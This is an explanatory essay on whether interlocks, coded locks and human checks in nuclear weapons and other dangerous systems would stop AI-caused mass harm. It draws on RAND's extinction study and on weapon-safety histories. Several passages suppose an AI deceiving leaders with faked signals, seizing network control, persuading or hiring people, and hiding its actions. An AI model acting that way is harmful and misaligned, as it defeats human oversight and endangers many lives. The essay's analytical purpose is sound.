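# Whether safety interlocks in nuclear and other weapons systems would prevent mass harm caused with AI

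## Safety interlocks and the argument that they would contain AI

A safety interlock is a device or rule that blocks a dangerous action until specified conditions are met. Nuclear weapons, armed drones, chemical plants and power stations have interlocks, which engineers and armed forces developed to prevent accidents and unauthorized use. Now that AI systems write software, operate equipment and advise officials, some people infer that the same safeguards would also prevent a catastrophe that an AI system caused or contributed to.

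Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts mostly fear that people will turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Either could cause mass harm, meaning an event that kills thousands of people or more. An argument that rules out human extinction may not rule out mass harm, which requires far fewer deaths.

### How interlocks work

A common example of a safety interlock is the one in a microwave oven, which cannot run with its door open because opening the door also opens switches in the circuit that produces the microwaves. The FDA (2015), the US regulator of food, drugs and radiation-emitting appliances, requires at least two working interlocks in every oven. At least one must be out of reach of a finger or a straight object 10 centimetres long, and makers normally have to conceal it. The standard covers ovens made after 6 October 1971 and was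 still in force in June 2026, according to *Performance Standards for Microwave and Radio Frequency Emitting Products* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations.

Industrial interlocks work the same way. The *interlocks* entry in Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, describes the simplest type as a single channel of sensors, logic units and a relay or similar switch. A double-channel interlock has two such channels, each able to prevent the dangerous state on its own. Layered safeguards extend this by placing several barriers, often of different kinds, between a fault and a disaster, and any one of them should be enough to prevent it.

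How much a second layer helps depends on whether the layers can fail together. Suppose each of a microwave oven's two door switches fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both switches fail at once in only one use in a million. But if a single fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses can disable both, the oven will run with its door open about that often. That is ten times better than with one switch, but a hundred times worse than if the failures were independent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. FDA's *Incident of Open Door Microwave Oven Operation Caused by a Loose Connector*, a letter to manufacturers, describes an oven in which a bare connector came loose, touched the terminal next to it and welded to it. This bypassed every interlock in the oven, and a user suffered excessive exposure to microwaves.

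A fail-safe design goes into a harmless state when something breaks. If a wire to an oven's door switch snaps, for example, the oven should shut off. This has little downside for an oven, because "off" is always harmless. The downside is much greater for an aircraft engine in flight, or for a weapon whose owner relies on it to deter an attack.

Many safeguards also include a person. That person is *in the loop* if the machine cannot act without their approval, and *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while they watch and can step in. People are *out of the loop* if nobody can stop the machine in time. Someone in or on the loop may still lack the time, information or inclination to object.

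### The always/never requirement

Nuclear safeguards differ from most others because wrongly preventing a nuclear weapon from working is a military failure, not just an inconvenience. Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, a documentary about US weapon safety, takes its title from two demands that policymakers made after the Second World War: that weapons always work if called upon, and that they never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malice. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* gives a similar official requirement, that a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never in any other circumstances.

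The "always" half exists to reduce an adversary's incentive to strike first. As Peter Feaver (2017) explained to the US Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, an adversary that believes a well-designed first strike could leave the arsenal unusable has a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. A system that fails safe too readily would therefore, in Feaver's phrase, "fail impotent". Designers meet the "never" half with safety devices inside the warhead, procedures for checking that an order is genuine, and coded locks.

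Measures that help ensure a nuclear weapon always works when ordered tend to make it harder to ensure that it never fires otherwise, and vice versa. A commander can guard against a surprise attack by giving lower-ranking officers the authority to fire in advance, but then more people are able to fire by mistake or without permission. A lock reduces that risk but adds a part that can break, or a code that has to arrive before the weapon works. *Nuclear Surety* distinguishes reliability, which concerns what must work, from safety, which concerns how things fail, and notes that not every US warhead type has every available safety feature because these features compete with performance. A chapter on cyber conflict and nuclear weapons in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* adds that nuclear weapons need stricter civilian control than ordinary weapons, and some measures that tighten this control make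 the always/never conflict worse.

Locks also change how people behave. Feaver described a "paradox of control" in which senior commanders who try harder to restrict their subordinates give them more reason to find workarounds, which the commanders may not know about or fully understand. He told the senators never to treat the balance as "solved", since it shifts with technology and world conditions. This matters for any argument about AI because the locks on nuclear weapons are a compromise made by people who had particular accidents, thieves and enemy strikes in mind, and who also had reasons to keep the locks few and quick to open.

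### Four routes to harm

Whether an interlock helps depends on how the harm comes about. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and rules by which a state orders or withholds nuclear use. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019) named three aims for modernising the US system: assuring control, avoiding accidents, and avoiding ill-informed or unwise use. Each aim addresses a different route to disaster. AI increases the danger from another route, which is outside Davis's subject because it involves no nuclear weapon.

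An *accident* is harm that nobody ordered. If an AI controller at a chemical plant misreads a temperature and keeps heating a vessel, a pressure switch will still cut the heat, provided it has its own sensor and does not take commands from the controller. Interlocks work best against this kind of harm because they respond to a physical quantity, such as pressure, regardless of whether the error began in a worn valve or a neural network.

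*Unauthorised use* is the use of a weapon by someone without the right to order it. An AI agent, or a person using one, might break into a military network and send a firing order that no commander gave. Coded locks are designed to prevent unauthorised use. The permissive action link, for instance, keeps a nuclear weapon unusable without a code held by higher authority.

*Misinformed use*, in which the right person gives the order because of false or misleading information, is harder for interlocks to prevent. If AI-made signals convinced a president that missiles were on their way and the president ordered a launch, the crew's checks would confirm that the order was genuine, and every lock would open as designed. Such deception is plausible, since AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear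 War, but Humans Might* (2026).

The remaining route is *harm that avoids guarded systems altogether*. An AI system might help a small group develop a dangerous pathogen using ordinary laboratory equipment, with no launch crew or coded lock to stop them. A slower version involves no dangerous act. Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon, researchers at the policy institute RAND, have modelled how people might gradually lose the ability to set their own goals as AI comes to shape every option they see. Boudreaux warns in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that there may be no clear moment when this loss happens. The loss is not itself mass harm, but it would leave a society badly placed to prevent mass harm. An interlock could not stop it, because an interlock needs a definite action to block.

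### The argument and its five assumptions

People tend to argue that AI could not use the dangerous systems to kill large numbers of people because those systems are locked.

1. To cause mass harm, an AI system, or a person using one, would have to act through dangerous systems that carry safeguards.
2. Those safeguards block the dangerous actions that AI would bring about.
3. The safeguards come in layers, with a person among them, so an action that gets past one layer meets another that stops it.
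4. The safeguards will be in place wherever and whenever the attempt comes.
5. Therefore the safeguards would prevent AI from causing mass harm.

The conclusion follows if the four premises are true, but each premise depends on an assumption that its supporters rarely state. Premise 1 assumes *coverage*, meaning that the harm must pass through a guarded system. Premise 2 assumes *fit*, meaning that the designers built the guard for this kind of failure. For example, a lock that checks whether a code is correct does not protect against a correct code sent for a bad reason.

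Premise 3 depends on two assumptions. The first, *independence*, is that safeguards do not fail together, which the loose connector disproved for the oven. The second, *human check*, is that the person in the loop really judges. A person who approves whatever the software recommends, a habit that psychologists call automation bias, is not a separate safeguard. Premise 4 depends on *persistence*, the assumption that the safeguard stays in place in every country and every plant, through crises and budget cuts, and after somebody decides that it slows things down.

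Two limits of the argument follow from the definitions alone. Interlocks do not cover harms that avoid the guarded systems, so the argument as stated is wrong if any such harm is possible. Interlocks also do little to stop misinformed use, because the order is genuine. Prevention then depends entirely on whether a leader or an adviser doubts the information on the screen in the few minutes available.

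Interlocks can still make particular disasters much less likely. That claim requires the five assumptions to hold only for the system and route in question, whereas the claim that interlocks would prevent mass harm fails if even one path is unguarded. For example, all five assumptions may hold for the accidental detonation of a warhead even though the first fails for a biology laboratory.

### RAND's study of extinction risk

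RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is the most thorough of those discussed here on whether AI could physically cause a catastrophe, and its conclusion appears to support the argument. RAND has advised on nuclear strategy since the cold war. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, worked on the study with an engineer and a mathematician, and described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would want to.

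The nuclear part of RAND's analysis, quoted at length in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), considers three ways AI might lead to nuclear use. A government might deliberately put AI into its decision chain. Misinformed use might follow if AI deceived the people with authority to launch, either with "soft" messaging about an adversary's intentions or with "hard" manipulation of technical data and signals. Unauthorised use might follow if AI gained control, most likely through computer networks, at a future time when nuclear safeguards were weak. RAND could find "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

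In Scientific American, Vermeer explains the "existing constraints" on nuclear weapons almost entirely by their physical limits rather than by locks and launch codes. He supposes that an AI has somehow gained the ability to launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, which means every safeguard has already failed. Even then, he argues, some people would survive. People are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. His conclusion would therefore hold even without permissive action links.

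The other two scenarios were less reassuring. The team judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100 per cent lethality, and that AI could help to spread them fast. The main obstacle was that isolated communities would shut themselves off. The AI would then have to find them while the power stations and data centres it relied on lost their human staff. The Sociable quotes the team's conclusion that it could not say whether this was a likely extinction risk and "cannot rule out the possibility". On the climate, carbon dioxide would not be enough to make the planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would. RAND accepted this as a true extinction threat but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. Chemical production on that scale would be difficult to hide from international monitoring, though monitoring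 only detects production, and people would then have to act on what it found.

From the three scenarios the team drew four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons or to run chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
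- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Interlocks directly affect the second item, and a sceptical human operator affects the third. The first and last matter a great deal for extinction but hardly at all for mass harm. One warhead over a large city would kill many thousands of people, even if nobody intended it and the AI did not survive long afterwards. Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios "could happen by accident". That may well be right, but it does not apply to a single mistaken launch or a release of toxic gas.

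Vermeer points out that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. RAND counts that as survival, even though about eight billion people would be dead. The study states this threshold openly: "A simple global catastrophe or societal collapse was not enough for us." Vermeer recommends cutting the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and researching AI safety, but he rejects shutting AI development down. None of this advice depends on locks.

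The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on risks of human extinction, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It mainly objected that RAND had measured the wrong thing, because those who seize power seldom kill everybody and usually kill only enough people to end resistance. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of nine million, and after which the Netherlands surrendered. The Observatory argued that an AI that had gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. It added that an AI might also manipulate people's beliefs through the media, or hire people.

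The Rotterdam figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it counts the dead of one air raid and leaves out the invading army already in the country. Nobody has shown that an AI could field a comparable force. But the general point is sound, and it weakens the interlock argument more than it weakens RAND's study. If an AI can gain control through a limited show of force, or through persuasion and money, many of the steps toward catastrophe would not involve guarded systems. A reader who commented on the reply defended the study, saying that RAND had deliberately considered only techniques that could cause extinction and was not offering reassurance about nuclear war. That seems a fair reading. The Observatory is also a little unfair to treat RAND's scenarios as strictly separate, since RAND says that a capable adversary might combine several methods.

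According to the Observatory's reply, the full RAND report treats both deception of decision-makers and unauthorised control of nuclear systems as serious risks, and denies that they are existential only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The study therefore does little to support the claim that safeguards would keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

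Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come closer to defending safeguards themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that it may transform society, but over decades and under the control of people and organisations. They would concentrate on keeping AI from gaining dangerous amounts of power, whereas many who fear advanced AI expect it to gain that power and hope to make its goals safe.

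The safeguards they list come mostly from established engineering. These include fail-safes, redundant components, and "circuit breakers" that halt operations when some measure crosses a threshold, like those stock exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading probably played a part. They also list the rule of least privilege from computer security, which gives each program or person only the access a task requires. They note that for jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole system.

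Narayanan and Kapoor argue for putting defences outside the AI system, starting with the example of phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a thief, so they argue that training it to refuse harmful requests will never work well. Filters on incoming mail and protections in the browser work whoever or whatever wrote the message. They extend this reasoning to biology, where they would screen the purchase of materials, and to AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. This is a serious argument that such defences suit threats from AI, because a barrier that responds to the dangerous act can work regardless of the intent behind it. They also argue that these defences would persist, because organisations adopt AI slowly where errors are costly, partly because regulators make them,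 and trust a system with major tasks only after it has proved itself on minor ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human approval does not support the interlock argument. They write that requiring a person to approve every AI decision loses most of the benefit of automation, so either the person approves decisions without really checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, and monitoring that brings in a person when something looks wrong. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If that prediction held, the human check would be protected from one sort of attack. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to their essay, argues that even if the effects of AI arrive gradually at first, it does not follow that AI is a normal technology. The reply allows that Narayanan and Kapoor's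 policy conclusions may be correct, but for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is not normal, a country must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their means of attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that societies can contain AI with familiar types of defence if they adapt and strengthen them for the purpose, whereas the interlock argument works only if existing defences are already enough. They think nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI, because the damage from an accident falls mainly on the country that allowed it, so no state gains by competing to be less careful. Nuclear weapons did produce an arms race, and Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and its own pressures.

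## Safety devices inside a nuclear warhead

A modern nuclear warhead has a pit of fissile material at its centre, surrounded by high explosive. Detonators set off the explosive, which crushes the pit inward. Open Nuclear Network's *High Explosives Testing in Nuclear Weapons Programmes* (2026) explains that this implosion must be precisely timed and symmetric. The detonators fire when they receive a burst of electricity from a unit called the firing set, so most of the safety devices in an American warhead are designed to keep electricity away from these parts until somebody deliberately arms the weapon.

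Much of the public information about these devices comes from engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the arming, firing and safety systems of US warheads. These engineers know the subject well, but they are describing their employer's work.

The first American bombs needed few safety devices because the nuclear material travelled in a separate capsule, which the crew usually inserted during the flight. When a bomber carrying a nuclear bomb crashed near Albuquerque in 1950, a nuclear explosion was impossible because the capsule was not in the bomb. In the late 1950s the United States changed to sealed weapons, which leave the factory with the pit already inside. Sealed weapons could be used at shorter notice and carried on missiles, but only switches and other components now prevented an intact weapon from detonating. Many switches had small motors that ran on 28-volt power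 from the aircraft. Others were flight-environment sensors, which closed a circuit when they detected the acceleration or air pressure of a real delivery.

### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed in flight, and the aircraft broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Its two nuclear bombs fell out. One broke apart when it hit the ground, and the other landed by parachute with little damage. Neither exploded. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) reprints the Pentagon's public summary of the accident, which contains little more detail than this.

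Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, gave a much more alarming account in a secret 1969 memo. Weaver describes his findings in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history of warhead safety from Sandia. The bomb with the parachute had four safety mechanisms, and the break-up and fall had damaged or activated three of them. Only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had kept the firing signal from the explosive. Jones added that crews had sometimes flown with a switch of this type already enabled because of shorted wires or human error.

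The switch held, but nobody knows how often it would hold if the same accident were repeated, so it is hard to say how close the bomb came to a nuclear explosion. The accident did expose two faults in the design. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose, so sensors meant to detect a deliberate drop may not distinguish between them. The four mechanisms were also not independent safeguards, since a single accident defeated three of them.

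A 1964 accident also showed how hard it was to plan for particular scenarios. A B-58 bomber carrying five nuclear weapons slid off an icy taxiway at an air base in Indiana and caught fire. According to Wolfgang (2012), *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, the weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated.

In the late 1960s a new safety group at Sandia began testing how components behaved in fires and crashes. Earlier engineers had calculated the odds of an accidental detonation in elaborate detail, but Plummer and Greenwood (1998) point out in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that some of their assumptions had no technical basis. For example, the engineers had assumed that soldered joints would melt in a fire and break the circuit. The tests showed that burnt wiring and circuit boards were unpredictable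 and could make new connections instead. The group filled a room with scorched parts and showed it to Sandia's managers and visiting defence officials. Within two years the group had a plan for a different kind of design.

### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

The new design, which Sandia calls Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, rests on three principles. *Isolation* means enclosing the parts essential for detonation in a barrier that blocks electrical energy, including lightning. A barrier with no opening would make the weapon unusable, so the designers add a gate called a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that stays shut in a crash or a fire.

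*Incompatibility* means that the gate opens only to a signal that does not occur naturally. Strong links respond to a "unique signal", a pattern that often consists of 24 events, each of which can be one of two kinds. This allows 2²⁴ (about 17 million) patterns, so a random sequence would be very unlikely to match. However, electrical faults are not random. They tend to produce steady currents or regular pulses, so engineers choose patterns that look nothing like these. Most strong links also allow only one attempt and lock in the safe position if any part of the sequence is wrong.

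A modern US weapon has two strong links, which unlock in response to different signal patterns. One responds to a signal of human intent. The Department of Defense requires a person to enter this signal and forbids storing it in the weapon. The other unlocks only after sensors have registered the expected flight. The intent signal is the main remedy for what happened at Goldsboro, because an accidental fall can produce sensor readings similar to those of a delivery but cannot produce a pattern that isn't stored in the bomb.

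*Inoperability* is needed because any barrier will eventually melt or break. Designers deliberately make at least one essential part, called a weak link, fragile enough to fail before the barriers do and disable the weapon. The weak link is often the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators, built with materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice cream bar and the strong link to a steel combination lock. In a fire, the ice cream would melt long before the lock softened.

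Strong and weak links protect the weapon passively, so nobody has to notice an accident or send a command. Donnell adds that the design has to be safe even in accidents its engineers never thought of.

### One bomb in normal delivery and in a fire

In a normal delivery, a bomber's crew receives a valid order and enters the intent signal, which opens the first strong link. The crew then releases the bomb, and its sensors check that it is falling as it should. Some bombs, for instance, arm only if they reach a set altitude and then go into free fall (Elliott, 2005, *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*). If the sequence is right, the second pattern goes to the second strong link, which opens. Energy can then reach the capacitor, which charges and fires the detonators.

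Missile warheads work in a similar way. Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks* describes the W76-1, which US submarines carry on Trident missiles. Its launch accelerometer closes several circuits only if the missile's boost phase goes as expected, after which the system receives power. Even then, two strong links, one electrical and one magnetic, block the path to the capacitor.

Now suppose the bomber crashes on take-off with the same bomb on board and its fuel catches fire. Damaged wiring sends stray current into the bomb. Wolfgang assumes that an accident like this will disable the bomb's simplest internal safety switch, leaving the two strong links. Nobody has entered the intent signal and the bomb has not made its flight, so both still block the current. The strong links become less reliable as the fire gets hotter, but by then the capacitor should have melted, after which it no longer matters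 whether they hold.

The capacitor, which serves as the weak link, must fail before the strong links do, but the first generation of devices did not always guarantee this. Plummer and Greenwood report that the capacitor was not always close to the strong links, so a local hot spot could damage a strong link first. Ideally the two kinds of link sit side by side so that they heat up together.

### When the explosive goes off anyway

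Electrical safeguards do not stop a fire or a violent impact from setting off the high explosive directly. In that case, *one-point safety* protects against a nuclear explosion. If the explosive starts to detonate at a single point, as it probably would in a crash, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT must not exceed one in a million. Warheads can meet this requirement because an explosion that spreads from one point does not squeeze the pit evenly.

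US weapons must achieve this through the basic design of the explosive and pit, without a removable safety device. According to Elliott, an early warhead, the W47, had such a device in its pit, a neutron-absorbing wire that had to be removed before use. The wire grew brittle with age and could snap during arming, leaving a piece inside, and the warhead might then fail to work. The designers abandoned the wire and modified the warheads.

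One-point safety does not stop the explosive from scattering plutonium. In 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft near Palomares in Spain. The explosive in two of the B-52's four bombs went off when they hit the ground, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. This is the worst kind of accident that has happened with US nuclear weapons, though it falls far short of mass harm.

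Insensitive high explosive makes this less likely because it is much harder to set off by heat or shock. It is also heavier and bulkier for the same energy, so some warheads do without it. According to Elliott, the designers of the W88, another submarine warhead, considered insensitive explosive but rejected it because of its size and weight.

### The Walske criteria and what they add up to

In the 1950s, US officials had only rough ideas of how safe nuclear weapons were or needed to be. One Pentagon study that Weaver describes proposed tolerating up to a 1 in 125 chance per year of an accidental atomic bomb explosion. Another estimated that if the weapons were on aircraft, there was a 1 in 5 chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion every decade, and that an accidental atomic bomb explosion was certain.

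Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that set requirements for US nuclear weapons, replaced such figures with a much stricter standard in a letter of 14 March 1968. Less than eight weeks earlier, a B-52 with four nuclear bombs had crashed and burned near Thule in Greenland. The Walske criteria set two limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation:

- one in a billion per weapon over its lifetime, in normal storage and operation;
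- one in a million per weapon for each accident or other abnormal event, such as a fire or a lightning strike.

The Department of Energy's August 2026 order, *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program*, keeps both limits. It also acknowledges that "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can give.

*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the US military stockpile contains about 3,700 warheads. If each warhead only just meets the first limit, the chance that any of them ever detonates by accident in normal conditions is at most 3,700 ÷ 1,000,000,000, or about 1 in 270,000. Over a 30-year service life, that averages about 1 in 8 million a year.

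Crashes and fires could add more risk than that. US nuclear weapons were in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, or about one a year. If accidents returned to that rate and each involved four warheads, as at Palomares and Thule, about 120 warheads would be in accidents over 30 years. The chance of at least one nuclear detonation would then be at most 120 in a million, or about 1 in 8,300. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because the air force stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on alert the day after the Thule crash, and Weaver's history lists no accident after 1980.

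None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear detonation, but that is weak evidence that the weapons meet the Walske criteria. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, a common statistical rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its probability is below about 3/*n*. The accident record is therefore compatible with a risk of about 9 per cent per accident, which is 90,000 times the limit of one in a million. Confirming that limit in this way would take about three million accidents without a detonation. The count of 32 is also too high for this calculation, because some of the early accidents involved bombs without their nuclear capsules.

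Testing whole weapons is no easier. Wolfgang writes that directly verifying a one-in-a-million probability would require testing tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than factories would ever make for the weapons. Tests for severe accidents often destroy the hardware, and Donnell adds that no number of tests could cover every possible accident.

Engineers build several safety subsystems, each with a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000, and multiply the rates. Two such subsystems give a combined rate of one in a million, and three give one in a billion. Engineers support these figures with computer models and with tests of components and larger assemblies. As with the door switches of a microwave oven, multiplying is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. To keep a single cause from defeating both strong links, designers generally use a different mechanism for each.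 Plummer and Greenwood admit, however, that lack of space has sometimes prevented designers from separating everything associated with the links. The official odds therefore depend on how well engineers understand the ways parts fail, and engineers have misjudged this before, as they did with solder.

The calculation for the stockpile also assumes that every warhead meets the standard. The Department of Defense says they all do, but the modern design spread slowly. Only half of US weapons had it in 1990, more than 20 years after Walske's letter, and in 1998 the oldest still had no strong links that needed a unique signal. The armed services had worried that extra switches would make weapons less reliable, and refitting old ones was expensive. According to Weaver, the later programme to modernise the B61 bomb included better strong and weak links but set aside more substantial safety proposals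 because of their cost and the time they would take.

### How far AI could affect these devices

For accidents, these devices satisfy the assumption of fit about as well as any safeguard could. The electrical strong link in the W76-1 has about 250 pieces, and people assemble such mechanisms by hand. According to Sandia Lab News, designers use mechanical parts because they behave predictably in an accident. This choice also leaves very little for AI to act on, since a strong link has no network connection and does not interpret information. If a faulty AI autopilot crashed a bomber, the capacitor would melt in the fire just as it would after a pilot's mistake.

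This isolation from software may not last. HSToday, reporting on a 2022 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor for the US Congress, says that current US nuclear weapons contain relatively little digital technology, but that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds them, plans to add more over the following two decades. The study, *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (GAO, 2022), found that NNSA had not fully implemented basic cybersecurity practices for the digital parts of weapons. GAO (2023) still described the work on these systems as in its early stages. These systems include the control unit inside the new B61-12 bomb, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2023).

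AI could also affect a warhead before it leaves the factory. In a podcast, a GAO official described manufacturing equipment as an indirect way to compromise the stockpile or raise doubts about its components. If an attacker used AI to find flaws in factory software, the mechanical design of the finished strong link would not help much. The Department of Energy now requires "digital assurance", meaning checks that nobody has tampered with the software and electronics of a weapon or of the equipment that makes and tests it. In its order, the department stresses the danger of sabotage that stops a weapon from working or makes it less reliable. Such sabotage would not cause a nuclear explosion by itself, but doubts about whether an arsenal works could make a crisis more dangerous.

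A much more serious limit is the narrow range of events these devices cover. The Walske criteria apply only until the weapon receives its arming signals, because from then on the weapon is supposed to work. The devices cannot prevent misinformed use, because the crew would enter the correct intent signal. Protection against unauthorized use is mainly the purpose of coded locks, such as the permissive action link, and of the guards and procedures around the weapon, rather than of strong links.

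According to Weaver, most participants in a 2012 workshop held by the American Association for the Advancement of Science and the Union of Concerned Scientists were not greatly worried about the safety of existing US warheads. They were far more concerned about cost, command and control, and new security threats, especially cyberattacks.

### Warheads in other countries

These figures and designs are American, but most nuclear weapons belong to other countries. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that nine countries have about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles. About 6,000 of these, or three in five, are not American.

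Very little is public about the safety devices in those warheads. Most nuclear-armed states disclose essentially nothing even about how many weapons they have, according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) at the Federation of American Scientists. Without published designs or standards, outsiders cannot estimate the odds of an accident for the Russian or Pakistani stockpile as they can for the American one. The absence of any known accidental nuclear detonation does not establish those odds, for the same reason that 32 American accidents could not.

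Nuclear states have exchanged some safety methods. Weaver names one channel for this, the agreement on nuclear defence cooperation that the United States and Britain have had since 1958. In the mid-1990s, studies by Sandia and a NATO workshop concluded that the five officially recognised nuclear powers would benefit from informal discussions of safety. Weaver suggests that more could be done with newer nuclear states such as India and Pakistan, but notes that a safer design may let an adversary keep its weapons at higher readiness.

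A country that stores its nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon, as the United States did with its early bombs, has little need for strong links in peacetime. It loses the protection of separate storage when it assembles the weapons, which it would be most likely to do in a crisis.

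## Codes, the two-person rule and the authority to launch

Strong links do little to stop a person who has the right equipment. Engineers have usually left the unique signals that open them unclassified, because keeping the signals secret would not make a weapon safer in a fire. *Use control* is meant to stop people from using a weapon without authorization. It combines coded locks, a rule against leaving anyone alone with a weapon, staff screening, and procedures for proving that an order comes from someone entitled to give it.

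### Why Kennedy ordered the locks

By 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases in Europe for its NATO allies to use in war. The allies provided aircraft and pilots, while American guards kept custody of the bombs. Late that year a congressional committee toured the bases and found, on one runway, an allied aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and a single 18-year-old American sentry with a carbine. When asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, the sentry said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

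The visitors judged this control inadequate and possibly illegal. Engineers at Los Alamos and Sandia proposed putting a coded switch inside each weapon. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which committed the government to putting such locks, called permissive action links, on the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, whether American or allied forces held them. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, argued that the locks would deter troops from using the weapons without orders in a crisis or in battle.

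American officers were a lesser worry. A general who had served under Thomas Power, head of Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964, later recalled fearing that Power "was not stable" and could, in some circumstances, have launched the force himself.

The armed services resisted the locks for years. They eventually accepted them, partly because in a crisis they could scatter locked weapons to protect them from attack and still control who used them, but installation was slow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had no locks, and the US commander there had orders to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without Kennedy's permission. In 1974, when Greece and Turkey came into conflict over Cyprus, the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons in the region still had no locks. Fitting the rest took two more years.

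The earliest links were three-digit combination locks. Later models accept codes of six or twelve digits and sit deep inside the weapon. Entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon, which must then go back to the factory. Some models accept several codes, so one transmission can unlock only a chosen group of weapons. How the devices work internally is secret.

Because the lock limits the number of wrong codes, an AI would gain no advantage from guessing quickly. A twelve-digit code has a trillion possible values. If the lock allowed ten attempts (the real number is not public), the chance of guessing the code would be one in 100 billion, whether the guesses were entered by hand or by software that could try a billion codes a second.

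Links do not cover every weapon. For decades, US submarines at sea carried missiles that needed no code from outside the boat. The navy relied on several keys and on procedures that involved much of the crew, because thieves and foreign troops are unlikely to board a submerged submarine and radio contact with one is unreliable. It added an external control only in the 1990s.

A lock also depends on the people who set its code. Bruce Blair, who served as a launch officer for Minuteman land-based missiles in the early 1970s, said that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros, and that the launch checklist required crews to make sure the dials showed only zeros. By his account this lasted until 1977. In 2014 the Air Force told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. Blair was describing his own former job, and the Air Force's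 denial was unequivocal, so it is hard to say who was right. His account fits Feaver's "paradox of control", because officers who feared that a missing code would stop them from retaliating had a strong motive to make the code trivial.

### Two people, both screened

US rules require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers must act together, and a launch normally requires two such crews in separate underground capsules.

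Suppose that one officer in 1,000 would be willing to launch without an order. If the officers' inclinations were independent, the chance that all four would be willing is one in a trillion. Requiring all four to agree is therefore excellent protection against a rogue individual, but it doesn't protect against a false order that looks real, because all four receive the same message and have the same reason to believe it.

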